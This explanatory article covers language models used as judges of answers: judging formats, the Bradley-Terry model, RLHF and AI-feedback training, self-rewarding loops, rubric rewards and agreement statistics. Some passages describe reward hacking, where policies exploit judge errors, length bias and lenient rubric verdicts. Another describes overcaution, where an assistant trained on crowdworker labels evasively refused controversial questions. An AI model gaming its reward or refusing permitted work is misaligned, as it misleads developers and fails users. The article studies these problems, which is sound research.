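# Using language models as judges of preferences: reliability, inherited bias, manipulation and the role of human feedback

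## What a language-model judge is and how its verdicts are used

An LLM judge is a large language model (LLM) that assesses the quality of one or more answers to a prompt. AI developers use these judges to compare models and to produce the training signal for new ones. People used to do both jobs by reading and rating answers. LLM judges became common in 2023, after chatbots had begun to write long, open-ended answers that older automatic tests could not grade.

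*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), one of the first systematic studies of language-model judges, includes an example that shows each part of the process. A user asks for the total cost of ten books: five copies of a science-fiction novel at $20 each, three history books at $30 each and two philosophy books at $45 each. Assistant A answers $115 and Assistant B answers $295. The judge, the 2023 version of OpenAI's GPT-4, is instructed to act impartially, weigh factors such as helpfulness, accuracy and level of detail, ignore the order and length of the answers, write a short explanation, and then print A, B or C, where C means a tie. GPT-4 began its explanation by calling B's answer correct and A's incorrect. It then calculated the three subtotals correctly ($100, $90 and $90), but added them up to $295 and printed B as its verdict.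 The correct total is $280, which GPT-4 reached when it was given the same problem without the assistants' answers.

Picking B is defensible because $295 is closer to the correct figure than $115. But the reason given for it is false, and anyone who saved only the verdict would miss that.

### Formats and outputs

Most judging prompts use one of three formats, which *LLMs-as-Judges* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2024) calls pointwise, pairwise and listwise. A pointwise judge scores a single answer. A pairwise judge picks the better of two answers, as in the bookstore case. A listwise judge puts a whole set in order, which suits tasks like ranking search results.

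Pointwise prompts are the simplest. A template in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) asks the judge to reason step by step and then give a rating from 1 to 10 for helpfulness, accuracy and clarity. *A Survey on LLM-as-a-Judge* (Gu, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists other common scales, such as 1 to 3, 1 to 5 and continuous scores from 0 to 100, along with yes/no questions such as whether an article supports a given sentence. Pairwise prompts vary mainly in whether they forbid ties, allow them, or split them into "both good" and "both bad".

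Pairwise judging scales poorly because the number of pairs grows with the square of the number of models. Six models make 15 pairs, and 100 models make 4,950. Single scores avoid this problem, but Zheng and colleagues warn that they can miss small differences between two answers and are likely to shift more than pairwise results when the judge model changes.

Scoring answers individually and comparing them in pairs are not fully interchangeable, so individual scores don't always predict the pairwise winner. Li and colleagues point out that a judge may score answer A at 5 and answer B at 4, yet fail to pick A when it compares the two side by side. Pairwise verdicts can also be circular, with A over B, B over C, and C over A. Two leaderboards built with the same judge and the same answers can therefore rank the models differently because they use different formats.

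Any of these prompts can also include a reference answer. Zheng and colleagues tested this on ten mathematics questions, showing GPT-4 each pair of answers in both orders, for a total of 20 judgements. With the default prompt, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer as correct in 14 of the 20. Telling it to solve the problem before judging cut these failures to 6. Having it solve the problem in a separate call, then putting that solution into the judging prompt, cut them to 3. These rates are for a 2023 model and are weak evidence about current ones, but the *Hitchhiker's Guide* still recommends a reference answer for factual tasks where the judge's own knowledge may be unreliable.

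A judge can return a result (a label, a number or a ranking), an explanation, and suggestions for improving the answer. Each word a language model writes depends on the words before it, so an explanation has to come before the verdict to influence it rather than just justify it. This is why both templates above ask for the reasoning first. Asking for the reasoning first doesn't guarantee a correct verdict, though. In the bookstore case, GPT-4 began its explanation by calling B correct, then wrote out a sum that arrived at B's wrong total.

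### Preference pairs and the Bradley-Terry model

To train on comparisons, developers store each one as a preference pair, consisting of a prompt, two answers, and a label for the preferred answer. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026), a survey for statisticians, includes an example from PRISM, a dataset of feedback from 1,500 people in 75 countries. The user asked who the South African president is. One model answered only "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 named Cyril Ramaphosa and added that political positions can change and that the user should check recent sources. The annotator preferred GPT-4's answer.

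The label records which answer was preferred, but not why. If the preferred answer was correct but also longer and more cautious, a single pair can't show which of these qualities explains the preference. Separating them requires many pairs, including some that compare a short correct answer with a long wrong one.

To turn such choices into scores, most systems use a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It assigns each answer a hidden positive strength, and the chance that A beats B is A's share of the two strengths added together. If each strength is written as the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

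P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))).

Suppose A scores 1.5 and B scores 0.5. The difference is 1, and the model predicts that A wins 1 / (1 + exp(−1)), or about 73%, of comparisons. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 3 gives about 95%. The prediction depends only on the difference, so scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would also give 73%, and a score of 1.5 can't be interpreted without another score to compare it with.

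A reward model is a language model that learns to produce these scores. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the usual construction, in which engineers take a trained language model and add a small layer that turns its internal state at the end of the answer into a single number. They then train the model on pairs of answers, adjusting its parameters to reduce the loss −log P(preferred answer wins). In the example above, the loss is 0.31 if the annotator chose A and 1.31 if the annotator chose B, so a surprising label changes the parameters more than an expected one. The finished reward model takes a prompt and an answer and returns a number with no explanation, so it needs little enough compute to run millions of times.

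The formula makes assumptions that real choices do not always meet. It ranks all answers to a prompt from worse to better, so it cannot represent circular verdicts, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. A reward model fitted to such verdicts will impose an order that was never in the data. The formula also treats all annotators as if they had the same preferences and were equally careful. A common fix, as Liu and colleagues explain, is to multiply the score difference by a reliability factor for each annotator. With a factor of 0.5, the 73% in the example falls to 62%, which describes an annotator whose choices follow the scores only loosely. This factor accounts for carelessness, but not for differences in what careful annotators want.

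### From pairs to a trained model

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses these parts in a fixed order. Developers start with a base model, which has only learned to continue text, and train it on example dialogues so that it answers questions. The result is the initial policy, the model that the rest of the process will change.

The policy then writes several answers to each prompt, and annotators compare them to produce pairs. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that made this procedure standard, annotators ranked between four and nine answers at a time; a ranking of nine yields 36 pairs. Next, engineers fit a reward model to the pairs. In the last stage, the policy answers more prompts, the reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm changes the policy's parameters so that high-scoring answers become more likely. No person needs to read anything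 during this stage.

If the score were the only goal, the policy could wander into text unlike anything the annotators ever saw, where the reward model's numbers are guesses. So the training objective subtracts a penalty for drift:

average reward − τ × KL(policy, starting model).

KL stands for the Kullback-Leibler divergence. To compute it, one takes answers that the policy writes, finds how many times more likely each has become than it was under the starting model, and averages the logarithms of those ratios. The constant τ sets the price of drift. For this objective there is an exact solution: the ideal policy gives each answer a probability proportional to its starting probability times exp(r/τ). With τ at 0.5, one extra point of score makes an answer about 7.4 times more likely relative to its rivals. (A popular shortcut from 2023, Direct Preference Optimization, rearranges this solution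 so that the policy can train on the pairs directly, with no separate reward model.)

### Where a model can stand in for a person

In the process as described, people supply all the judgement. A language model can replace them in three places.

A language-model judge can score a benchmark. For MT-Bench, Zheng and colleagues wrote 80 questions, each with a follow-up, and had GPT-4 rate a model's 160 answers from 1 to 10. The average is the model's score. MT-Bench can detect differences that older tests miss. Training LLaMA-7B, a base model from Meta, on about 3,000 good conversations raised its MT-Bench score from 2.74 to 5.95, while its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, rose only from 35.2 to 37.3. Zheng and colleagues think the model quickly learned a style that GPT-4 prefers. Whether that is progress depends on how closely GPT-4's preferences match those of the model's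 users.

A language-model judge can label training pairs in place of human annotators, while the later stages of training stay the same. This is called reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF). Its best-known early form is Constitutional AI, in which a short list of written principles guides the labelling.

A language-model judge can also provide the reward during training. It scores each new answer as the policy produces it, and the score is used directly in the update. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes this as the direct variant of RLAIF. Where a program can check the answer, as with a sum or a piece of code, developers can use the program for the reward instead, but there is no such program for tone, helpfulness or safety.

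The same mistake does different amounts of damage in these three places. Suppose a judge scores 99% of a policy's answers to some prompt correctly but overrates the remaining 1%, a bad kind of answer, by 3 points. For simplicity, suppose all the other answers have equal scores. On a benchmark, the flaw affects one answer in a hundred and doesn't change the models being tested. Developers do select for benchmark scores over many releases, which creates some pressure towards the bad answer, but it acts slowly. If the same judge supplies the reward, with τ at 0.5, the formula above increases the bad answer's weight by a factor of exp(6), about 400. The trained policy then gives that answer about 80% of the time, up from 1%. Tripling τ to 1.5 holds the share to about 7%, but it slows every genuine improvement just as much.

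Labelling falls in between, because wrong labels reach the policy through a reward model that learns from them, but the pairs stay fixed and a person can inspect them before training begins. When the judge gives the reward during training, the answers it scores come from a policy that has already moved towards whatever scored well. Liu and colleagues point out more generally that a reward model can predict existing labels accurately and still fail on the answers that training steers the policy towards. The symptoms they list are repetitive, wordy or stylistically exaggerated answers that score well but that people dislike.

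Developers accept this risk largely because human labels are expensive. *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) estimated that a preference label cost $0.67 from a human and $0.06 from an AI. The human figure assumes a Google Cloud price of 11 cents per 50 words and an average of 304 words to read. At those rates, labeling 100,000 pairs would cost $67,000 with humans and $6,000 with AI. The estimate is old and leaves out annotator training, higher pay for experts and the work of setting up the judge, so the ratio of about 11 to 1 is more useful than the amounts. According to Lambert, data budgets of $100,000 to $1 million kept open research groups away from RLHF.

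Speed matters as well, since a team can run a judge on each new version of a model without recruiting annotators. The verdicts are also repeatable, but only while the prompt and the model stay the same. A judge set to its least random mode will give nearly the same verdict on the same input, which a tired annotator may not. But Gu and colleagues report that small changes in the prompt can change the result, and Zheng and colleagues caution that later versions of GPT-4 may not reproduce the examples in their paper.

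Whether a language-model judge is worth using depends partly on whether it agrees with people. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 matched human votes more than 80% of the time, about as often as people matched one another, and much of the confidence in LLM judges comes from results like this. It also depends on whether the judge stays reliable when a policy is trained against it or a person writes an answer to fool it. Agreement rates do not settle this, because researchers measure them on ordinary answers, where the invented judge above would also have an excellent rate.

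The third question is whether human preference should be the standard at all, and if so, whose. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* observes that with AI labels, the preferences in the trained model no longer trace back to any sample of people. Human labels do, but Liu and colleagues note that statisticians still have to choose whether to target the average taste, the taste of a particular group, or that of each user. This problem does not arise for the price of ten books, which arithmetic settles. But another MT-Bench prompt is for an engaging travel blog post about Hawaii, which has no answer key, so someone has to decide whose taste counts before anyone can measure whether a judge matches it.

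## Training on a model's verdicts instead of human labels

When a language model does the labelling, people still have to choose the prompts, decide what counts as a good answer and usually supply some example answers or preference labels to start from. The main methods differ in how much of this work they leave to people. Researchers ran the best-known experiments between 2022 and 2024 on models that have since been replaced, so the percentages they reported are out of date, though some of the procedures are still in use.

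### Constitutional AI

Anthropic trained its early assistants on two kinds of human label, one marking the more helpful answer and the other the more harmless one. When judging harmlessness, crowdworkers rewarded evasive replies, so the assistant often refused to discuss controversial questions. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) replaced the human harmlessness labels with the verdicts of a model applying 16 written principles, but kept the human helpfulness labels.

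The first stage produced answers for the new model to imitate. Bai and colleagues started with an assistant that had been trained on human feedback to be helpful, but not to avoid harm, and gave it prompts designed to provoke bad answers. In one example, the user wanted help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, and the assistant recommended a fictitious app. The researchers then asked the assistant to identify what was harmful in its answer, and it described the hacking as an invasion of privacy and possibly illegal. When they asked it to rewrite the answer without the harmful content, the new version advised against the hacking. They repeated the critique and rewrite four times for each prompt, drawing a principle at random each time. They then trained a fresh pretrained model on the revised answers, mixed with ordinary helpful ones so that it would stay useful.

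Writing a critique before revising helped small models, but large models revised their answers about as well without one. Many critiques from the largest model, with 52 billion parameters, were inaccurate or overstated, yet its revisions were generally less harmful than the original answers. Bai and colleagues kept the critiques partly because they might make the model's reasoning easier to inspect, which is a weaker benefit if the reasoning is often wrong.

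The second stage follows the usual RLHF procedure, except that an LLM judge replaces the human labelers. The model from the first stage writes two answers to each provoking prompt. The judge sees the conversation, one of the principles, and the two answers as options (A) and (B). One principle is to choose the answer that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The researchers use the probabilities that the judge assigns to the two letters as the label, for example 0.7 for A and 0.3 for B. These graded labels gave much better results than all-or-nothing ones.

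When the judge was asked to reason first, its reasoning usually named a winner, so the probabilities that followed were nearly 0 or 1. Policies trained on these labels gave more extreme answers. The remedy was to clamp every probability to between 40% and 60%. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, a 99% preference implies a score difference of about 4.6, while a 60% preference implies only 0.4. The reward model still learns which answer is better, but the labels train it toward a much smaller score difference.

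People still labelled 135,296 helpfulness pairs, more than 40% of the reward model's training data. AI labelled the other 182,831 pairs, for harmlessness. People also wrote the principles, 42,496 of the provoking prompts (a model generated the rest), and the worked examples that showed the models how to critique, revise and judge.

To test the result, crowdworkers talked with two models at once and chose between their answers at each turn. They found the model trained on AI feedback more harmless than the one trained on human harmlessness labels, and it almost never gave evasive answers. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of replacing human labels with AI labels, because the crowdworkers' instructions had also changed. The earlier crowdworkers had simply chosen the more harmless answer, which favoured evasion. The new ones were told that when both answers were equally harmless,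 they should prefer one that explained its objections. The human-labelled model was therefore trained on one standard and tested on another. The experiment does show that a developer can change the standard by rewriting a few sentences, without paying for a new round of labelling.

Bai and colleagues also rewrote some of those principles, because after too much training the model became overly harsh or added stock reassurance to most of its answers to provocative prompts. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, it rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are." The rewritten principles discouraged accusatory and exaggerated answers, and the behaviour seemed to improve.

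### AI labels against human labels

Constitutional AI mixed human and AI labels, so its results don't show how well one kind would work in place of the other. In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Google researchers tested this directly on summaries of Reddit posts, helpful dialogue and harmless dialogue. They trained one reward model on human labels and another on AI labels, then used each to train a copy of the same policy. The policy was the extra-small version of PaLM 2, Google's model family at the time, and the judge was the large version.

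Their prompt gives the judge a text and two candidate answers, and ends with "Preferred Response=". The researchers take the probabilities that the next token is "1" or "2" and rescale them to add up to 1. To reduce position bias, where the order of the answers affects the verdict, they run the comparison again with the answers swapped and average the results. If the judge gives a summary an 80% chance of being better when it comes first but only 40% when it comes second, the label is 60%.

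Human evaluators then compared each trained policy with the supervised model it started from. For summaries, they preferred the AI-feedback policy 71% of the time and the human-feedback policy 73% of the time. For helpful dialogue, the figures were 63% and 64%. When evaluators compared the two trained policies with each other, they preferred the AI-feedback policy in 50% of summary comparisons and 52% of dialogue comparisons, neither of which differs significantly from an even split. Evaluators rated harmlessness separately for each answer and found 88% of the AI-feedback policy's answers harmless, against 76% for the human-feedback policy and 64% for the starting model.

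Policies with equal win rates can have different faults. The researchers read the summaries and noticed that the human-feedback policy sometimes invented plausible details, such as the author's age, while the AI-feedback policy sometimes wrote run-on sentences. A blind check of 70 examples found no significant difference in accuracy, coverage or coherence, but a sample that small could easily miss a real difference.

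Human labels also helped to produce the AI labels. The researchers tested several wordings of the judge's prompt on 3,000 to 4,000 human-labelled examples per task and used the best one for each task. On summaries, this choice raised the judge's agreement with people from 69.8% to 78.0%. The experiment therefore shows that a few thousand human labels, used to tune a judge, can replace a much larger set. Combining the AI and human labels was no better than using human labels alone.

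The judge's size affected the final policy less than the agreement rates would suggest. The extra-small PaLM 2 agreed with people on 62.7% of the summary pairs, against 78.0% for the large one. Yet a policy trained on the extra-small model's labels beat the starting model 68% of the time, compared with 71% for one trained on the large model's labels, and the difference was not statistically significant. One plausible reason is that a reward model averages over many pairs, which partly cancels out random errors but not systematic ones.

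The same researchers also tried direct RLAIF, which avoids using a reward model that goes out of date as the policy changes. The judge rates each answer from 1 to 10, and the researchers multiply each possible rating by its probability and add up the results. If the judge puts 20% on 6, 50% on 7 and 30% on 8, the score is 7.1. This method distinguishes between answers that would get the same score if only the most likely rating counted. The researchers then rescale the scores to lie between −1 and 1.

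With the extra-small model as judge, the direct version beat the starting model in 74% of summary comparisons, against 68% for the version that passed the same judge's verdicts through a reward model. When people compared summaries from the two versions, they preferred the direct version's 60% of the time. The direct version needs more computation because a language model has to score every answer the policy writes. For helpful dialogue, the judge and the starting policy were the same model, and training still produced a policy that people preferred to the original 66% of the time.

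### Feedback or a stronger teacher

By early 2024, developers of open models were reporting large gains from GPT-4's feedback. Most of those models had first learned by imitating answers from GPT-3.5, a weaker model, so GPT-4 contributed nothing until the feedback stage. In *A Critical Evaluation of AI Feedback for Aligning Large Language Models*, Sharma, Keh and colleagues (2024) asked whether a simpler use of GPT-4 would have worked as well.

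They compared two ways of using the same set of user prompts. In the first, they trained a base model to imitate GPT-3.5's answers to 10% of the prompts, then trained it on GPT-4's preferences between answers to the other 90%. In the second, they trained the base model to imitate GPT-4's answers to all the prompts. They tested the resulting models on AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions on which an LLM judge compares each answer with one from an older reference model.

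Feedback improved on imitating GPT-3.5 by more than 10 percentage points for most base models. But imitating GPT-4 alone matched or beat the feedback method for every base model. The same happened when Claude replaced GPT-4. When GPT-4 both wrote the initial answers and supplied the preferences, the feedback stage added little or nothing, even though the test favoured feedback, since the same judge, with the same prompt, supplied both the training labels and the final verdicts.

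Sharma and colleagues illustrate one possible cause with a toy problem in which there are 100 possible answers, ranked by quality. A teacher's answers cluster around the 80th percentile and a student's around the 40th. A student that imitates the teacher soon answers about as well as the teacher. A student that receives feedback on pairs of its own answers improves too, but almost none of those answers are as good as the teacher's, so even perfect labels give it almost no examples of that quality to learn from.

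A second experiment suggests that the quality of the sampled answers is at most part of the explanation. The researchers swapped preference data between two base models of similar size. Mistral 7B reached a win rate of 71.1% when the student answers in its preference pairs were its own and 68.5% when they came from Llama 7B. Llama 7B reached 45.0% with its own answers and 47.6% with Mistral's. The win rate differed by more than 20 points between the two models but by about 3 points between the two sources of answers.

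Sharma and colleagues do not extend the objection to human feedback, because people can often recognise a good answer that they would not take the trouble to write. A strong language model can write the answer itself, which can take less computation than reading and comparing two. AI feedback may still work despite the objection, since a stronger teacher cannot explain the Google result in which the judge and the starting policy were the same model. But when the judge is stronger than the policy, a claimed gain from AI feedback has to exceed the gain from training the policy to imitate the judge.

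Some researchers have deliberately used weaker judges. *Your Weak LLM is Secretly a Strong Teacher for Alignment* (2024) trains a small model on a limited set of labelled pairs, then uses it to label a much larger unlabelled set. It argues that on some tasks the strongest models give feedback that is only slightly better. People still supply the first set of labels, which influence the policy through a model that is cheap to run.

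### Models that judge their own answers

A developer with the strongest available model has no better one to imitate, but it can have the model write answers, judge them, and train on its own verdicts. Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) did this in *Self-Rewarding Language Models* with Llama 2 70B, a base model from Meta.

Training began with 3,200 human-written answers to imitate and 1,630 examples of judging, which the researchers derived from answers that people had ranked. A model wrote the justifications and scores for the judging examples, and the researchers kept only those whose scores ranked the answers as people had. After this first round, they used no new human labels.

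In each later round, a separate fixed model writes new prompts. The model in training writes four answers to each prompt and scores each answer three times on a five-point rubric, with points for qualities such as relevance and clarity. The highest-scoring and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt form a preference pair, and the model trains on these pairs with Direct Preference Optimization. The updated model then writes and scores the answers in the next round.

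On the second version of AlpacaEval, where GPT-4 compares a model's answers with those of GPT-4 Turbo, the win rate rose from 9.94% after the supervised first round to 15.38% after the second and 20.44% after the third. Over the same rounds, the average length of an answer rose from 1,092 to 1,552 and then 2,552. LLM judges often favour longer answers, so the win rate alone can't show how much of the gain is due to quality, as Yuan and colleagues acknowledge. They also compared answers to 50 prompts themselves, without knowing which model had written which, and saw the same upward trend. This is some evidence that quality improved, though people may favour long answers too.

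The model also improved as a judge, mostly before the self-training loop began. When trained only on human-written answers, it agreed with human rankings on 65.1% of pairs. Adding the judging examples raised this to 78.7%, and two rounds of self-training raised it to 81.7%. Most of the improvement therefore came from human rankings, even though the method's appeal is that it needs few of them. The wording of the rubric mattered even more. Before any training on judging, a different five-point scale gave agreement of only 26.6%, compared with 65.1% for the scale used in these results.

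The model improved less at mathematics and reasoning than at writing and the humanities. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, fell from 60.3% to 57.7% over the two self-training rounds. Yuan and colleagues suspect that their starting data contained too few reasoning tasks, and say the method mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has. *Process-based Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2025) describes poor results in mathematics as a general weakness of earlier self-rewarding methods, and has the model judge each step of a solution instead of the whole answer.

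The judge may also be the bottleneck, because the loop trains the model to write better answers but doesn't directly train it to judge better. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) adds a third role for the same model. As writer, it gives seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts. As judge, it scores each answer 11 times, for a total of about 385,000 judgements a round. As meta-judge, it compares pairs of judgements on the answer whose scores varied most, in both orders, to decide which applied the rubric more accurately. The best and worst judgements form a pair that trains the model's judging, just as pairs of answers train its writing.

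The method also limits length. Suppose the best answer to a prompt scores 5 and the worst scores 1. With a tolerance of 0.1, or a tenth of the gap between those scores, the researchers treat all answers scoring at least 4.6 as equally good and choose the shortest as the winner. They choose the longest answer scoring at most 1.4 as the loser. A long answer therefore has to be clearly better than the shorter ones to win.

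The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model already tuned to follow instructions, and first trained it on the judging examples that Yuan and colleagues had derived from human rankings. The table gives its win rate on AlpacaEval 2, statistically corrected for length, with the average answer length in brackets.

| Round | Self-rewarding with length control | Meta-rewarding |
|---|---|---|
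| Start | 25.5% (1,943) | 25.5% (1,943) |
| 1 | 26.9% (1,983) | 27.9% (1,949) |
| 2 | 30.4% (1,940) | 32.7% (2,001) |
| 3 | 34.9% (1,967) | 35.5% (2,064) |
| 4 | 35.5% (2,005) | 39.4% (2,003) |

Response length stayed almost constant, so these gains are more convincing than those of the first experiment. The self-rewarding version nearly stopped improving in the fourth round, while the meta-rewarding version gained another 4 points. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* attributes the difference to training the judge. But the judge was trained only in the first two rounds, so the benefit would need to have lasted into the fourth. A single round is also weak evidence of when either method stops improving. The benchmark's judge was again GPT-4.

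*Why Self-Rewarding Works* (2026) analyses a simplified loop in which the reward for an answer is the logarithm of the probability the model already gives it, rather than a verdict the model writes. Each round of training aims to double the gap in log-probability between two answers. If one answer is 4 times as likely as another, the next round aims to make it 16 times as likely, and the round after that 256 times. The loop therefore shifts probability towards answers the model already favoured. This helps when the most likely answer is usually right and the model only sometimes gives a different one, but it is harmful when the model is confidently wrong.

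### Rewards from another model's expectations

A second model can supply the probabilities instead. Gorbett and Shirazi (2026), in *Label-Free Reinforcement Learning via Cross-Model Entropy*, reward an answer according to how likely a separate model finds it. Neither people nor models label any pairs. For each token, a word or piece of a word, the reward is

r = log P(token | prompt and preceding tokens),

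where P is the second model's probability. In their example, a thoughtful answer has an average reward of −0.6 per token, which corresponds to a typical token probability of about 55%. An empty, circular answer averages −3.4, or about 3%.

Training uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), in which the model being trained writes several answers to the same prompt and learns from how each answer's reward compares with the group's average. Gorbett and Shirazi applied it to small models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters. The only direct human input was a set of prompts, though the second model had already been instruction-tuned. For the four models that had not completed instruction tuning, two LLM judges from different companies preferred the trained version to its starting point in 55.0% to 71.4% of comparisons.

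Part of that gain does not come from the second model's knowledge. With Qwen2.5-0.5B as the policy, a second model with random weights produced a win rate of 55.8%. Every properly trained second model did better, up to 70.0%, and using Qwen2.5-0.5B as its own scorer gave 63.0%. The choice of second model clearly matters, but 50% is the wrong baseline for measuring how much.

The results against training on preference labels are also weaker than the paper suggests. Gorbett and Shirazi's method won 44.0% of the time in direct comparisons with Direct Preference Optimization, which they write that it "matches". The two methods were closer when each was compared with the same third model, with win rates of 36.2% and 37.6%. Coming that close without any preference labels is still notable for a model of this size.

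The method rewards what the second model predicts, whether or not it is true, so a common misconception could score higher than an unfamiliar fact. The objective also pushes the policy towards the second model's writing style, which makes it similar to the imitation that Sharma and colleagues found hard to outperform. Gorbett and Shirazi did not observe a collapse into that style, but they did not test long training runs.

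### Rubrics as rewards

A rubric divides the judgement into criteria that people can read, whereas a reward based on likelihoods comes with no explanation and an overall score explains little more. Lambert describes rubric rewards as a recent extension of AI feedback to tasks whose answers no program can check. The published experiments do not establish how much any current commercial model's training depends on rubric rewards.

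Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, use rubrics written for individual prompts, with a weight for each criterion. An LLM judge decides whether the answer satisfies each one. When all the weights are positive, the reward is

R = (w₁g₁ + w₂g₂ + … + wₙgₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ),

where w is a criterion's weight and g is 1 if the judge considers it satisfied and 0 if not. The reward therefore lies between 0 and 1. A rubric can also give negative weights to faults, in which case an answer earns the points by avoiding them.

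Suppose a user asks how to treat a minor burn from a hot pan, and the rubric has three criteria:

- The answer advises cooling the burn under running water (weight 5).
- It warns against using both ice and butter (weight 3).
- It explains when to see a doctor (weight 2).

Answer A covers the water and the doctor but doesn't warn against ice or butter. It earns 7 of 10 points, a reward of 0.7. Answer B covers the water and warns against ice, but leaves out butter and the doctor. It should earn 5 points, a reward of 0.5, because the second criterion requires both warnings. If the judge marks that criterion as satisfied by the ice warning alone, B's reward rises to 0.8, which is higher than A's.

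GRPO makes the error more damaging than the small difference between 0.7 and 0.8 implies, because it subtracts the group's average reward and divides by the standard deviation. If A and B are the only two answers in the group, the higher-scored one gets +1 and the other −1, however small the gap. The single wrong verdict swaps these values, so training makes the incomplete answer more likely and the better one less likely.

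Errors of this kind are common enough to matter. Mahmoud and colleagues compared several judges with the majority verdict of three leading 2026 models. On medical rubrics, GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, agreed with the majority on 92.1% of criteria, and the older and cheaper GPT-4o-mini agreed on 82.9%. If each disagreement counts as an error and errors were independent, a rubric with three criteria would contain at least one wrong verdict about 22% of the time with GPT-OSS-120B and 43% of the time with GPT-4o-mini. Real rubrics are often longer, which makes an error more likely. Not every error changes which answer wins, but a policy in training produces many answers, so there are many chances for one to do so.

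The errors also tend to be lenient. On science rubrics, GPT-4o-mini wrongly credited 19.8% of criteria and wrongly rejected only 4.4%. Mahmoud and colleagues note that cheap judges are still commonly used for this kind of training, partly because stronger ones cost much more to run.

With rubrics, people specify in advance what a good answer should contain instead of comparing answers. Constitutional AI used 16 principles for its entire set of harmlessness prompts, whereas the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues used a separate rubric for each of the 12,519 prompts in its medical training set and 19,806 in its science set. A person or a model has to write all those criteria and decide how many points each is worth, such as 5 for running water and 3 for a warning about ice and butter.

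## How well judges agree with people, and what agreement shows

Before developers let an LLM judge mark criteria or label pairs, they need to check its verdicts against some standard. The usual check is an agreement rate, which researchers measure by running the judge on pairs of answers that people have already judged and counting how often the verdicts match. This rate depends on the judge, but also on how easy the pairs are, how researchers treat ties, and how often people agree with one another.

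### The MT-Bench study

The best-known agreement figure comes from a 2023 study by Zheng and colleagues, who collected answers to the MT-Bench questions from six models, ranging from LLaMA-13B, a base model, to GPT-4. They paid 58 annotators, mostly graduate students, to compare pairs of answers, and collected about 3,000 votes. GPT-4 judged each pair in both orders, and the researchers recorded a tie when its two verdicts conflicted.

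On first-turn answers, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen annotator 85% of the time, and two annotators agreed with each other 81% of the time. Both figures leave out ties, so guessing would score 50%. With ties included, they fall to 66% and 63%, and guessing would score 33%.

Leaving out ties makes an inconsistent judge look better than it is. Zheng and colleagues also tested three judges on about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare two anonymous chatbots. Without ties, GPT-4 agreed with users 87% of the time, Claude 84% and GPT-3.5 83%. With ties, the figures were 64%, 53% and 54%. Claude and GPT-3.5 contradicted themselves more often than GPT-4 when the order of the answers changed, and the figures without ties exclude those cases.

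Agreement also varied around the average, from about 70% when the two models being compared were close in quality to nearly 100% when one was far better. A developer testing whether this month's model beats last month's is usually comparing close models, so the lower figure is more relevant.

When an annotator disagreed with GPT-4, Zheng and colleagues showed the annotator GPT-4's verdict and explanation. Annotators called the verdict reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. The researchers suggest that GPT-4 may help people judge better. But the annotators saw no argument for their original choice, so the result could also mean that a fluent explanation persuaded them.

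### The limit that human disagreement sets

GPT-4 agreed with people more often than they agreed with each other, which can happen when a judge simply sides with the majority. Suppose that on every pair, 80% of people prefer answer A and 20% prefer answer B. Two random people agree when both pick A or both pick B, which happens 0.8² + 0.2² = 68% of the time. A judge that always picks A agrees with a random person 80% of the time. No judge can do better in this example, because it gives one verdict per pair and one person in five disagrees with even the majority's choice.

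Zheng and colleagues estimated this ceiling by comparing the majority verdict on each question with the individual votes. It was 90% without ties and 81% with them. GPT-4's agreement was 5 points below the ceiling without ties and 15 points below it with them. If someone reports 95% agreement on questions like these, they have probably used easier pairs or removed the ones people disagreed on.

Whether the ceiling is a problem depends on why people disagree. Annotators may disagree because one of them made a mistake, such as getting the price of ten books wrong, or because they prefer different travel posts. An agreement rate counts both the same way.

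### Correcting for chance

Raw agreement also gives credit for lucky matches. The usual correction is Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e),

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected if the two raters kept their overall habits but chose independently. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

Suppose a person and a judge compare 100 pairs, each picks A 50 times and B 50 times, and they agree on 86. By chance they would both pick A on 25% of pairs and both pick B on 25%, so p_e is 0.5. Kappa is (0.86 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 0.72.

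Now suppose they check 100 answers for dangerous advice, and each passes 90 as safe. They agree that 3 answers are dangerous, but each also flags 7 that the other passes. They again agree on 86 of the 100, but p_e is now 0.9² + 0.1² = 0.82, so kappa is only 0.04 / 0.18 = 0.22. The low value reflects how rarely they agreed on which answers were dangerous, just 3 of the 17 that either of them flagged. Raw agreement alone would not distinguish this case from the previous one.

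### Twenty-one judges and a puzzling gap

Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, argue that raw agreement has made LLM judges look much better than they are. In March and April 2026 they collected about 541,000 judgments on MT-Bench, JudgeBench and RewardBench from 21 judges, released between April 2024 (Mixtral 8x22B) and March 2026. One set of runs compared a single verdict per item with the benchmark's label. Another repeated each item three to five times in both orders, and a third measured the effects of order and length. The researchers turned off or limited built-in reasoning in models that had it, so the results mostly describe quick verdicts.

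On MT-Bench, every judge's kappa was 34 to 41 points below its raw agreement. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest kappa, at 0.511, with raw agreement of 0.849. Norman and colleagues call this gap "kappa deflation" and attribute it to chance agreement, which raw agreement does not separate from skill.

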